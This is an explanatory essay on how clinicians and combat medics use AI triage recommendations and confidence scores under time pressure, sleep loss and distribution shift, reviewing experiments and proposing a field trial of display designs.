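In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma providers from six hospital systems worked through 12 vignettes based on real cases. The researchers chose borderline cases. In each one, a recorded voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings for about a minute and a half while a clock counted down. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether the patient needed each treatment. Each participant had no support for three cases, the synthesis for three, and the synthesis with recommendations for six. The researchers simulated the AI system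 so that nine of each participant's 12 recommendations were right and three were wrong. They excluded one participant whose videos failed, which left 34 people and 816 decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

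The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no support, and accuracy rose from about 56% to about 65%. The synthesis alone had no detectable effect, though its interval includes both a modest harm and a near doubling of the odds. The two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations improved on the synthesis alone. Neither display slowed people down.

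The experiment also can't show whether a risk score helps on its own, because the scores and the recommendations always appeared together. No participant saw a confidence score.

### Deciding before the advice arrives

The timing of the answers supports the view that clinicians decide early. Participants chose about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs but before hearing any examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their answers. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

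| Participant's position when the recommendation was due | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Had already moved on | 103 | 31 |
| Had chosen the opposite answer and kept it | 51 | 29 |
| Had chosen the opposite answer and switched | 15 | 2 |
| Already agreed, or had no answer yet | 137 | 40 |

The two middle rows show how participants responded when the recommendation differed from their own answer. They switched to a right recommendation in 15 of 66 cases (23%) and to a wrong one in 2 of 31 (6%). This pattern is consistent with appropriate reliance, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap. The clinicians rarely changed their answers, and they kept 51 wrong ones even though the screen showed the right one. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been correct 75% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than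 they were.

Participants who hadn't yet decided may have been easier to mislead. In 12 cases, a wrong recommendation appeared before the participant had chosen an answer, and in six of them the participant then gave the wrong answer. Twelve cases are too few to support a conclusion, but the result fits the idea that people who make an early judgement are less influenced by advice, whether it is good or bad.

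The recommendations probably helped, but these counts suggest that the odds ratio of 1.80 may overstate how much. Participants corrected a wrong answer after a recommendation appeared in only 16 of the 408 decisions (4%) in the recommendation condition, too few to explain a rise of about nine points. Among the final answers that participants gave while the voice was still speaking, 64% were right in the recommendation condition and 55% in the synthesis condition, even though the two screens were the same until the voice stopped. Part of that gap arises because the early answers exclude mistakes that participants later corrected. The rest may be chance, or participants may have listened differently because they expected a recommendation.

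Participants' accounts afterwards varied as much as their behaviour. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician thought that even a wrong recommendation was useful because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident said that in a real emergency "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Participants also ranked the synthesis as more effective than no support, although it did not measurably improve their decisions.

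### Advice that comes first

People give too much weight to advice when it comes first and they have little time. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they take in other evidence, but they tend to stop adjusting too soon.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring with a version of the odds calculation used for likelihood ratios. A person who weighs everything correctly multiplies her starting odds by the ratio for her own findings and the ratio for the algorithm's output. An anchored person raises the algorithm's ratio to a power β greater than 1:

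odds after = odds before × ratio for her findings × (ratio for the output)^β

Suppose the medic starts with even odds that a man is bleeding, and her examination makes bleeding eight times as likely. The phone then shows Level I, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.18. If she weighs it correctly, her odds are 8 × 0.18, or 1.44, which is a 59% chance of bleeding. If she gives the screen too much weight, with a β of 1.5, her odds fall to 0.61, a 38% chance.

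Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time reduces anchoring on an algorithm's prediction by asking 47 online workers to predict whether school students would pass a course. The workers saw the algorithm's prediction and ten facts about each student, such as hours of study and past failures. After 15 practice cases with feedback, they judged 36 more under time limits of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

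On the other 28 cases, participants rejected about 10% of predictions whatever the time limit. Extra time therefore led people to reject more of the planted errors without rejecting more predictions in general, a selective effect that most of the confidence displays lacked. But the planted errors were unusually easy to catch, because the algorithm had got those students right before the researchers changed its predictions. The stated accuracy figures imply that the algorithm itself got seven of the other 28 cases wrong. Rejections in those 28 cases did not rise with time, so an extra 15 seconds probably did little to help people find the algorithm's own mistakes.

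Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* with laypeople, who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien.

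In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Time pressure didn't significantly increase how often they followed bad advice, apparently because people who had worked against the clock kept their hurried habits after it disappeared. If medics do the same, one who has just treated casualties under fire may keep rushing after the shooting stops.

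The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each of its 316 participants the clocks either throughout or not at all. Time pressure now significantly increased how often people followed bad advice when they saw it immediately. Under pressure, they also followed it more often than people who answered before seeing it, but they decided faster and were about as accurate overall. In the first experiment, people under pressure took 39 seconds per patient when the advice came first and 56 seconds when it came second, a difference of more than a minute over four casualties.

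These results support the FDA's claim about urgency better than the aerospace paper it cites does, at least for people without expertise. Individuals also differed in how much they followed bad advice, and those who followed it more in the first half of the session tended to do so again in the second. An instructor could therefore look for this tendency during training.

### Advice that comes second

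Mastrianni and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao, Gomez and Huang in which participants made a first decision on a spatial or counting task, then saw the AI's recommendation. Participants with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues add that the effect varied with the task and with the stage at which the time pressure began.

Together, these experiments suggest that time pressure makes people stay with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. This would explain why both sides of the dispute have evidence. Mastrianni and colleagues note that none of the three teams tested people with expertise in the task, but the trauma clinicians in Mastrianni's study held on to their first answers, as Cao's hurried participants did.

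AI advice can help physicians whether it comes before or after their own assessment, provided they have time to consider it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written cases to diagnose. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when a language model gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second. The two AI arrangements did not differ significantly overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% interval, 1.1 to 16). Physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, so the trial provides little evidence about emergencies.

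The language model also seems to have anchored on the physician's answer when it received that answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the model did. A second opinion is of little use as a check if it copies the first. APPRAISE-HRI avoids this problem because it receives only vital signs, but an app that passed the medic's typed suspicions to a language model would not.

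APPRAISE-HRI may take up to ten minutes to produce its first rating, so a medic may see the rating before or after she examines the casualty. If she has already examined him, the rating is a second opinion, and the greater risk is that she will dismiss it. If she has put the cuff on a quiet casualty and gone to treat someone else, the rating will be her first information about him, and the greater risk is that a "low" rating will make her examination less thorough.

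Software developers can't solve this by changing when the advice appears. Early advice rests on little data, so it is more likely to be wrong, and it is more likely to influence a clinician who hasn't yet decided. Later advice can use the whole examination, but by then, as the trauma experiment showed, many clinicians have moved on. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could tell clinicians how likely the next piece of information is to change the recommendation, and how long it will take to get. On the medic's phone, this might read "Next blood pressure could change this rating: 40 seconds". Nobody has tested such a message, but it would use the algorithm's uncertainty to help a hurried clinician decide whether to wait.

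### Spending time where confidence is low

A confidence score could also help the medic divide her time. Rastogi and colleagues work out how to do this for a fixed total. Their rule gives every high-confidence case the minimum time and divides what is left among the low-confidence ones:

(share of low-confidence cases × time for each) + (share of high-confidence cases × minimum time) = average time per case

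Suppose the medic has eight minutes for her four casualties, an average of two minutes each. The app has high confidence in three of its ratings and low confidence in the fourth. If a safe look takes at least one minute, she spends one minute on each of those three men and has five left for the fourth.

The rule is optimal only if extra time makes people more accurate on low-confidence cases and less accurate on high-confidence ones, where thinking longer leads them to reject good advice. The second condition may well not hold for a medic who spends the extra time on her hands-on examination. The rule also allots the least time to cases where the algorithm is confident but wrong, so Rastogi and colleagues recommend a minimum time above zero. In the skin-cancer experiment, the algorithm was confident in two of its three errors.

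A second experiment tested the rule by giving people 25 seconds for low-confidence predictions and 10 for high-confidence ones. Overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. When the screen also displayed the algorithm's confidence to justify the time limit, people became better at rejecting wrong predictions that had low confidence, but overall accuracy did not improve.

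### A live confidence display in the cockpit

The closest early test of a changing confidence display in an emergency involved pilots. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, the small wing at the back. Each needs a different response, and the wrong one may stall the aircraft.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with no aid, with a status display that identified the icing condition, or with a command display that gave them instructions. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that most of the pilots' errors came from following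 the aid even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it. This is a reason not to treat the trauma experiment as a general case for recommendations, because the trauma clinicians had usually made up their minds before the recommendation came, whereas the pilots already had the aid's advice when they had to respond.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) then tested whether showing the aid's confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle the ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence, updated continually.

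Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals matter most for the medic because they suggest that the pilots used the aid's falling confidence together with the aircraft's behaviour to recognise a mistake in time to correct it, and did not just follow the aid less often.

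This result is more encouraging than most of those on static confidence scores, plausibly because the pilots were experts at flying, received new evidence every second, and could undo a wrong action. The medic's situation is similar when she can keep reassessing a casualty, for example during a long wait for evacuation, but much less so when she has to put one man on a vehicle that is about to leave. The experiment also compared live confidence with a single reliability figure, so it doesn't show how either group would have done with no aid. It also doesn't show that the three changing levels APPRAISE-HRI already displays would help in the same way. A change from Level III to Level II means that the estimated risk has fallen, but the software's confidence in that estimate may not have.

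### Twenty hours awake

A tired person might be expected to accept the aid's answer because doing so takes less effort. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people come to follow wrong advice: they may skip some of the checks, see contrary evidence but give it too little weight, or look at that evidence without taking it in. Sleep loss could plausibly make all three more common.

The same three researchers had tested this directly in an experiment published in 2011. They trained 32 engineering students for four hours to run a simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When something failed, an automated aid named the fault. Half of the students then had to make the repair themselves, while for the others the aid made it once they confirmed the diagnosis. The students could check any diagnosis by opening readings and graphs,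 and the researchers warned them to do so because the aid was not perfect.

Each student worked one session by day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of its last block in the second session, when it gave its first wrong diagnosis. Half of the students encountered this error in the day session and half in the night session.

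| | Day | Night, after 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent before ordering a repair, with the aid | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more and were much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Each student met only one error, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about four times in 100. The extra checking seems to explain the gap. By day, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened on average 61.5% of the readings that would have exposed it, while those who caught the error had opened all of them. The aid's level of automation made no difference to how much students checked or how often they followed the wrong diagnosis.

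The students may have known that they were impaired and compensated by taking more care. They still rated the night session as harder work, and even with the aid's help they were slower at night on a side task, clicking an icon to confirm a radio link. The aid that carried out repairs let students diagnose faults as quickly at night as by day, but they had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it.

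For the medic, the side task might be another casualty. If tiredness makes her check one man's readings more thoroughly, she may take longer to notice that another has stopped shouting. The researchers suggest that the extra checking may occur mainly when people have little else to do, because activity helps them stay awake. A medic with four casualties may therefore be too busy to show this effect.

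Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, repeated part of the experiment without the sleep loss. They tested 49 people on the same simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The morning group again monitored the system more. Unlike the afternoon group, they also made more checks when the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis than they had when it was right. But the extra checking didn't lead to better diagnoses. On average, only 17% of the repairs people ordered after the aid's first error were correct, with no significant difference between the groups.

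Training may explain the contrast with the Berlin students, who had practised for four hours and passed a test before the experiment, while Clegg's participants had about an hour to learn the simulation. Opening the right graph doesn't help someone who can't interpret it. Similarly, a tired medic who rechecks a blood pressure of 84/66 will benefit only if she knows which injuries could produce it.

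Clegg and colleagues also gave participants a second set of tasks to do at once, including watching for a red warning light. They noticed the light 85% of the time at 5 p.m. and 64% of the time at 5 a.m. The drop appeared only when another task, tracking a moving target, was at its most difficult. People generally rated monitoring as the least important task, so it was the one they neglected. A medic could similarly overlook a silent colour change on a phone showing that a casualty has moved from Level II to Level III, but a vibration would be harder to miss.

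This evidence doesn't support the simplest argument for minimal cues, that exhausted people will obey the screen anyway. It better supports making any check quick and specific, since a tired medic may be willing to check but can't do so for every patient. It also somewhat supports letting medics see the app fail in training. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, people who had never seen the aid make a mistake were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

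In these laboratory experiments, only the Berlin students had gone without sleep, and only for one night. Medics in the field may sleep too little for weeks, and fear could narrow their attention in ways that tiredness alone does not. No published experiment appears to have tested confidence cues on sleep-deprived clinicians, so nobody knows whether a tired medic who sees "60% confident" would examine the casualty again, reject the rating without checking, or fail to notice the number.

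## Whether the scores and the findings hold for medics in the field

A "60% confident" label is useful to a medic only if outputs with that label are right about 60% of the time where she works. Developers check this on patient recordings, mostly from civilians in ambulances and hospitals. Her patients and sensors may differ from those in the recordings, a problem called distribution shift, and the scores can then be wrong without any sign of it on the screen. Medics also differ from the people in the experiments, most of whom were physicians, students or laypeople.

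### How a shift breaks the scores

Suppose 100 outputs on a medic's phone each have a confidence score of 90%. In the developers' data, 90 of them would be right, but in the field only 65 are. A medic who follows all 100 acts on 35 errors instead of 10. If she could have judged 70 of those casualties correctly on her own, she makes five more errors by following the outputs, even though their high scores made them seem to need the least checking.

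A change in the proportion of casualties who are bleeding could cause most of that damage by itself. If a score is calculated for patients like those in the APPRAISE-HRI validation, 9.2% of whom were bleeding, an answer of "not bleeding" with a 90% score means the casualty has a 10% risk of bleeding, or odds of 0.11. After an explosion that leaves 30% of casualties bleeding, the starting odds are 4.2 times as high, so his odds become 0.47 and his risk 32%. The answer now has a 68% chance of being right, while an answer of "bleeding" with the same 90% score would have a 97% chance. The phone's scores would therefore be too high for "not bleeding" and too low for "bleeding". Developers who knew the new rate of bleeding could correct both errors by multiplying every patient's odds of bleeding by the same factor.

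That correction fails when the readings change meaning. A fit 20-year-old can lose a lot of blood before his blood pressure drops. After a tourniquet stops the bleeding, his heart can keep racing because of the blood he has already lost. Ketamine, a common battlefield painkiller, tends to raise heart rate and blood pressure, so it can hide a fall in blood pressure. The injuries also differ from those in civilian records. *A model to simulate human cardio-respiratory responses to airway obstruction* reports that penetrating head and neck wounds account for up to 25% of casualties in current conflicts involving Israeli and Ukrainian forces. These wounds often block the airway and bleed heavily, so a fast pulse may have two causes.

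The sensors also add errors. Cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers, which weakens the signal from a fingertip sensor, and a moving vehicle shakes the sensor. Missing readings can also cause errors. In a hospital, nurses measure a patient more often when they are worried, so a model can learn to treat frequent readings as a bad sign. In the field, a gap may only mean that the medic was busy with someone else. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) cites a preprint on sepsis whose title links such "observation-process features" to a larger shift between two intensive-care databases.

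Developers often can't model these problems because their data don't record them. *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag for Shift-Robust Intraoperative EEG* (2026), a study of risk scores during surgery, used an open dataset that doesn't record when patients lost blood or received drugs to raise their blood pressure. It therefore couldn't account for shift during acute haemorrhage, when a medic would need the score. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026), which forecasts six vital signs, makes no claims about treatment because its data didn't reliably record treatment over time.

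Fuller records may not solve the problem either. The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a competition to predict which trauma patients would need life-saving treatment. *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026) reports the second-year results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of patients in need whom a model identifies and the share of other patients it correctly rules out. Random guessing would score 50%. Using vital signs alone, five of the nine teams passed 70% in predicting who would need blood products, and none passed 80%. With injuries, laboratory results, procedures and medications added, four passed 70% and one passed 80%. These figures show how much uncertainty a well-calibrated confidence score would have to convey, although they don't measure calibration itself.

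### Confidence on outside data

Several recent studies have tested whether confidence scores remain accurate on new patients, though none used combat casualties. The most dramatic failure is in a study of chronic kidney disease, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026). All five of its models ranked patients perfectly on the original data, and isotonic recalibration reduced the expected calibration error to zero. That calibration did not hold on 100 intensive-care patients from another dataset. The paper presents this as a stress test on a small demonstration sample, so it shows that perfect internal results do not guarantee good calibration on other patients, but not how large the error would be in a working clinic.

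*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) is closer to emergency care. The researchers used gene activity to predict deaths from sepsis, with conformal prediction sets designed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. When they left out each of four patient groups in turn and tested on it, actual coverage varied substantially. When they calibrated on outcomes from the left-out group itself, coverage returned to nearly 90%. They also warn that a model can still rank patients correctly in a new hospital after its confidence estimates have become unreliable. So even if the app is good at picking out the sickest men, a medical service can't assume that its percentages are reliable.

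The sensor in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) resembles one a medic might use. The study estimated blood pressure from optical pulse signals and tested the uncertainty estimates on outside datasets. Models built from the start to predict their own uncertainty did much better than the others, but even their estimates needed checking on each new dataset. Recalibration substantially improved estimates from Monte Carlo dropout, and it tended to matter more when the new data differed more from the old.

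Calibration can also be good on average but poor when it matters most. *Physiology as Topology* (2026) describes a system that forecasts the course of intensive-care patients. Recalibration cut its overall calibration error from 7.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But the error was about 1.5 points when patients were decompensating, meaning their bodies could no longer make up for the illness or injury, compared with 0.5 points at baseline. An error of 1.5 points would rarely change a decision, but the pattern matters more than the size of the error because a bleeding casualty's readings are most likely to conflict as he approaches collapse.

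### When the label points the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how people respond to misleading confidence labels. In the experiment, 184 people each answered 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label was appropriate on eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice, low for wrong), reversed on seven, and medium on the other five.

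| | Label matched the advice | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness, rated from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Automation bias here is the number of times people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the number of times they kept it. Conservatism bias is the number of times people kept a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by the number of times they switched. A value of 1 means both happened equally often. The largest effect was therefore on right advice labelled low-confidence, which people mostly rejected. For the medic, that would mean ignoring a correct warning because the phone showed low confidence.

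Fregosi and colleagues call the labels "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated algorithm will sometimes be right with low confidence. The experiment shows that people follow the label, which helps them when it matches whether the advice is right and hurts them when it doesn't. Sceptics of confidence scores would predict this. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions, and if right advice was more common among the eight puzzles in one than among the seven in the other, that alone would have widened the gap in accuracy.

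Every puzzle had a label, so the experiment can't show whether a misleading label is worse than none. The picture-classification study by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues made that comparison and found that showing confidence made people less accurate when they used the worst algorithm. Together, the two experiments make it likely that a confidence display can do harm when it is poorly calibrated, though both tested laypeople.

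People may not notice when labels are misleading. Participants rated misleading labels only 0.12 points less useful than matching ones. The difference was statistically significant, and Fregosi and colleagues take it as a sign that people partly sensed the mismatch. But the label itself affected the ratings much more, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A medical service therefore may not be able to rely on medics' complaints to identify bad scores.

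### What monitoring can fix

Defenders of confidence displays reply that a service can detect such failures and correct them. The sepsis and blood-pressure studies support the claim about correction, since recalibration on the new patients largely restored coverage in one and improved the uncertainty estimates in the other. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* also cites work by Liou and colleagues on a malnutrition model that a large healthcare system had to recalibrate after launch.

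A service can detect a large failure in the scores from only a few cases. Suppose it learns the true condition of 20 casualties whose outputs carried a 90% score, and investigates if five or more of those outputs were wrong. If only 65% of such outputs are right, this rule will trigger an investigation about 88% of the time. If the scores are accurate, it will trigger one needlessly about 4% of the time. The rule is much less likely to detect smaller failures. If 80% of such outputs are right, it will trigger an investigation only 37% of the time. Recalibrating the scores requires even more data, usually from hundreds of casualties.

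Learning what was wrong with each casualty is harder. A field hospital can record whether surgeons found bleeding, and someone can match that record to the phone's log. But casualties who die before evacuation may never get a diagnosis, and those with low ratings who stay with their unit may not either. Leaving out the deaths makes low ratings look safer than they are if any of those casualties had low ratings and were bleeding. Leaving out those who stayed, who were probably fine, makes low ratings look more dangerous than they are. The service would have to follow up a sample of both groups to know which error is larger.

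Monitoring also can't protect the first casualties in a new campaign, when the scores are least reliable and there are no outcomes yet. As a precaution, the display could show risk levels without a confidence score until the first outcomes arrive. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* recommends that a live system display its uncertainty and be able to abstain, or pass the case to someone else, when the input is unfamiliar. Abstaining needs a message that medics won't read as "not bleeding", which is how clinicians may have read the abstentions in the vignette study.

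### Physicians and medics

Even if the scores are sound, medics may use them differently than physicians do. Physicians train for years to weigh one explanation against another, while many combat medics train for months and learn mainly what to do and in what order.

Medics may be easier to mislead than physicians because they have less diagnostic training. In the abstention study, wrong predictions harmed the decisions of nurse practitioners and physician assistants more than those of physicians. In the skin-disease study, written explanations misled laypeople but not physicians. If this pattern extends to medics, both the benefit of correct outputs and the harm from wrong ones will be greater for them than for physicians.

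Drilled protocols could protect medics instead. Under U.S. military guidelines for tactical combat casualty care, a medic who finds both a blocked airway and bleeding treats the airway first unless the blood loss is massive. She learns this order in training, and a rating on her phone doesn't change it. None of the groups in those clinical studies had a drill for the task they were given, so the differences by training may overstate how easily a medic can be misled.

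Both expectations could be right for different casualties. The drill works well for the man with the mangled leg. It trains the medic to examine the quiet man's abdomen, but not to judge how much a soft abdomen should reassure her when his pulse is 120. Protocols may therefore protect her least when bleeding is hidden, which is when the app is supposed to help most. Drill can even pass on the algorithm's errors, because a well-trained medic whose card reads "Level III: evacuate" will act on a wrong Level III without hesitation.

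### What armed forces have tried

Páleník, Soták and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on medics in *Conversational AI in tactical combat casualty care*. They asked 42 Czech combat medics to adjust a ventilator in ten simulated scenarios, five with advice from GPT-4o and five without. Each setting could earn zero, one or two points, according to the trial's registration (Charles University, *Conversational AI in Tactical Casualty Care*). Medics scored 79.7% higher with the AI, and less experienced medics gained the most.

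The AI's recommendations still scored higher than the medics who used them, so the medics lost some of the benefit by changing good advice, misreading it or entering it wrongly. That counts against the simplest fear that people with little training will copy whatever the screen shows. But the trial can't show how they would treat bad advice, because its published results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. The trial also didn't vary a confidence or uncertainty cue.

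The gains may not carry over to triage. They were largest for the volume of each breath, which is calculated from the patient's ideal body weight, a task well suited to software. *TC3-VLM*, a paper on AI for combat casualty care, cites evidence that general-purpose models in emergency settings overtriage patients but still miss some of the most serious cases. Páleník and colleagues say that the system isn't ready for operational use.

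DARPA's In the Moment programme has studied a different question, whether medics will hand triage decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to measure how closely an AI's priorities match a person's. Researchers give each person a series of hard choices, such as whether to treat several moderately wounded patients or one badly wounded patient. They turn the answers into a profile of that person's priorities, then compare it with the AI's pattern of choices.

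*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on the American trials, which recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics. The analysis included 64 of the 75. People trusted an AI somewhat more when its choices resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.22. When they had to choose between an AI matched to their own choices and an unadjusted one, they preferred the matched AI 85% of the time.

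The British trials took place in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes how medics reviewed decisions by a simulated lead medic that either matched or opposed their own priorities. The medics learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. No results appear to be public yet, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

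Neither set of trials is described as varying a confidence cue, and the task wouldn't suit a test of one. The researchers chose dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an attacker or his victim first. These dilemmas suit a study of values, but they provide no way to judge whether a medic who delegated was relying on the AI appropriately.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a related pilot, tested explanations by showing triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. Some could open an explanation with a button, some saw it automatically, and others had none. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. They were 36% lower for participants who had no explanation, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

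Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, but their estimates suggest a larger effect on people who disagreed. Removing the explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among those who disagreed and by about 0.90 among those who agreed. These effects did not differ significantly, so the pilot doesn't establish which group explanations affected more. It measured trust ratings, not decisions, and did not vary a confidence cue.

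The U.S. Army's headset tool, MXR-CDS Triage, is at an earlier stage. Caldwell (2026), in *Mixed-Reality Applications for Use in Clinical Decision Support*, describes a board of casualties that appears in the medic's view and receives live data from the military's existing record system. The tool suggests a triage category, which the medic can override, and alerts her when a patient's condition or category changes or the network disconnects. The disconnection alert tells her that the data may be out of date, but Caldwell lists no display of how reliable the suggested category is. Sister applications for burns and surgery have improved accuracy in laboratory tests. In August 2026 the triage tool was at technology readiness level 3, an early experimental stage, with field evaluations planned for that summer and for April 2027.

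The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge in November 2026 came closer to the load a medic would face. In *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, Herschbach (2026) reports that drones and robot dogs searched disaster scenes staged with actors and manikins, and that the winning team sent its findings to medics' tablets as colour-coded pins. Neither Herschbach nor Pamplin mentions a confidence cue. The prize was for systems that found and assessed casualties well, so teams had little reason to compare ways of displaying uncertainty.

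### The missing experiment

An experiment to answer this question would test combat medics who are under load and short of sleep, using an algorithm whose errors the researchers know. Each medic would use one of four displays of the same underlying ratings. A fifth group would work without the app.

Suppose a casualty is bleeding internally but has nearly normal readings. The algorithm estimates his risk at 15%, just below an evacuation threshold of 20%, and the estimate is uncertain.

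| Display | What the medic sees | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "15 of 100 like him are bleeding", with a line at 20 | She finds a tense abdomen and moves him above the line |
| Risk levels | Two bars, "average" | She re-examines him as the protocol requires |
| Reasons | Two bars, with "blood pressure 118/76, pulse 92" | She checks the readings and looks for evidence the app lacks |
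| Abstention | "No rating. Bleeding NOT ruled out." | She examines him at least as carefully as the men with ratings |

The triage challenge is a model for the setting of an experiment on displays. Pamplin describes courses with up to 50 casualties, smoke, poor light and patients who deteriorate, where chest sensors record the actors' true heart and breathing rates and GPS tracks the medics. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a medic in a rehearsal plugging a wound in one patient's thigh while a man shouts that someone else is trapped and can't breathe. The experiment needs that kind of competition for attention, and a vehicle that leaves on time whether or not the medic has decided.

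Actors can't produce the blood pressure of a man with a ruptured spleen, so the phone would have to replay recordings from real patients whose diagnoses are known. An instructor would tell the medic what she finds when she rechecks the cuff or feels the abdomen. The wrong ratings should be the algorithm's own mistakes on those recordings, because errors that researchers plant in easy cases are easier to catch. Some should come from bad readings and others from accurate readings that point to the wrong conclusion, since displaying the algorithm's reasons might help medics catch only the mistakes caused by bad readings.

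Each medic would complete one session rested and another after several nights of about four hours' sleep, with different casualties in each. Half of the medics would do the tired session first. Asking a medic for her own judgement before showing her each rating would slow her down and commit her to an answer, and the experiments on time pressure suggest this would change how she used the advice. The group without the app could instead show which casualties medics tend to misjudge unaided. The main results would be how often medics followed right and wrong ratings, how many bleeding men they left behind, and how long the other casualties waited.

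Such a trial would be large. Comparing four displays with one another involves six comparisons, which require a stricter statistical standard than a single comparison. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often medics follow wrong ratings would then take about 600 decisions on wrong ratings for each display. If each medic met five wrong ratings per session, the trial would need about 120 medics for each display and 480 in all, and more once similarities among one medic's decisions were taken into account. The American In the Moment trials recruited 75 people and the Czech trial 42. Testing whether sleep loss changes which display works best would take several times as many medics as comparing the displays alone.

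A service could start by testing the two displays it is most likely to buy, which would need roughly 80 medics plus a group without the app. It could then repeat the test with the better display on casualties for whom a displayed "90%" should be 65%, to measure how much harm the display does when it is miscalibrated. Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, call for urgent research on such tools in high-stress care with few resources, and expect casualty rates not seen since the Second World War. In such a war, medics would use these displays on patients unlike any in the developers' data, and nobody would have much time to check the scores.
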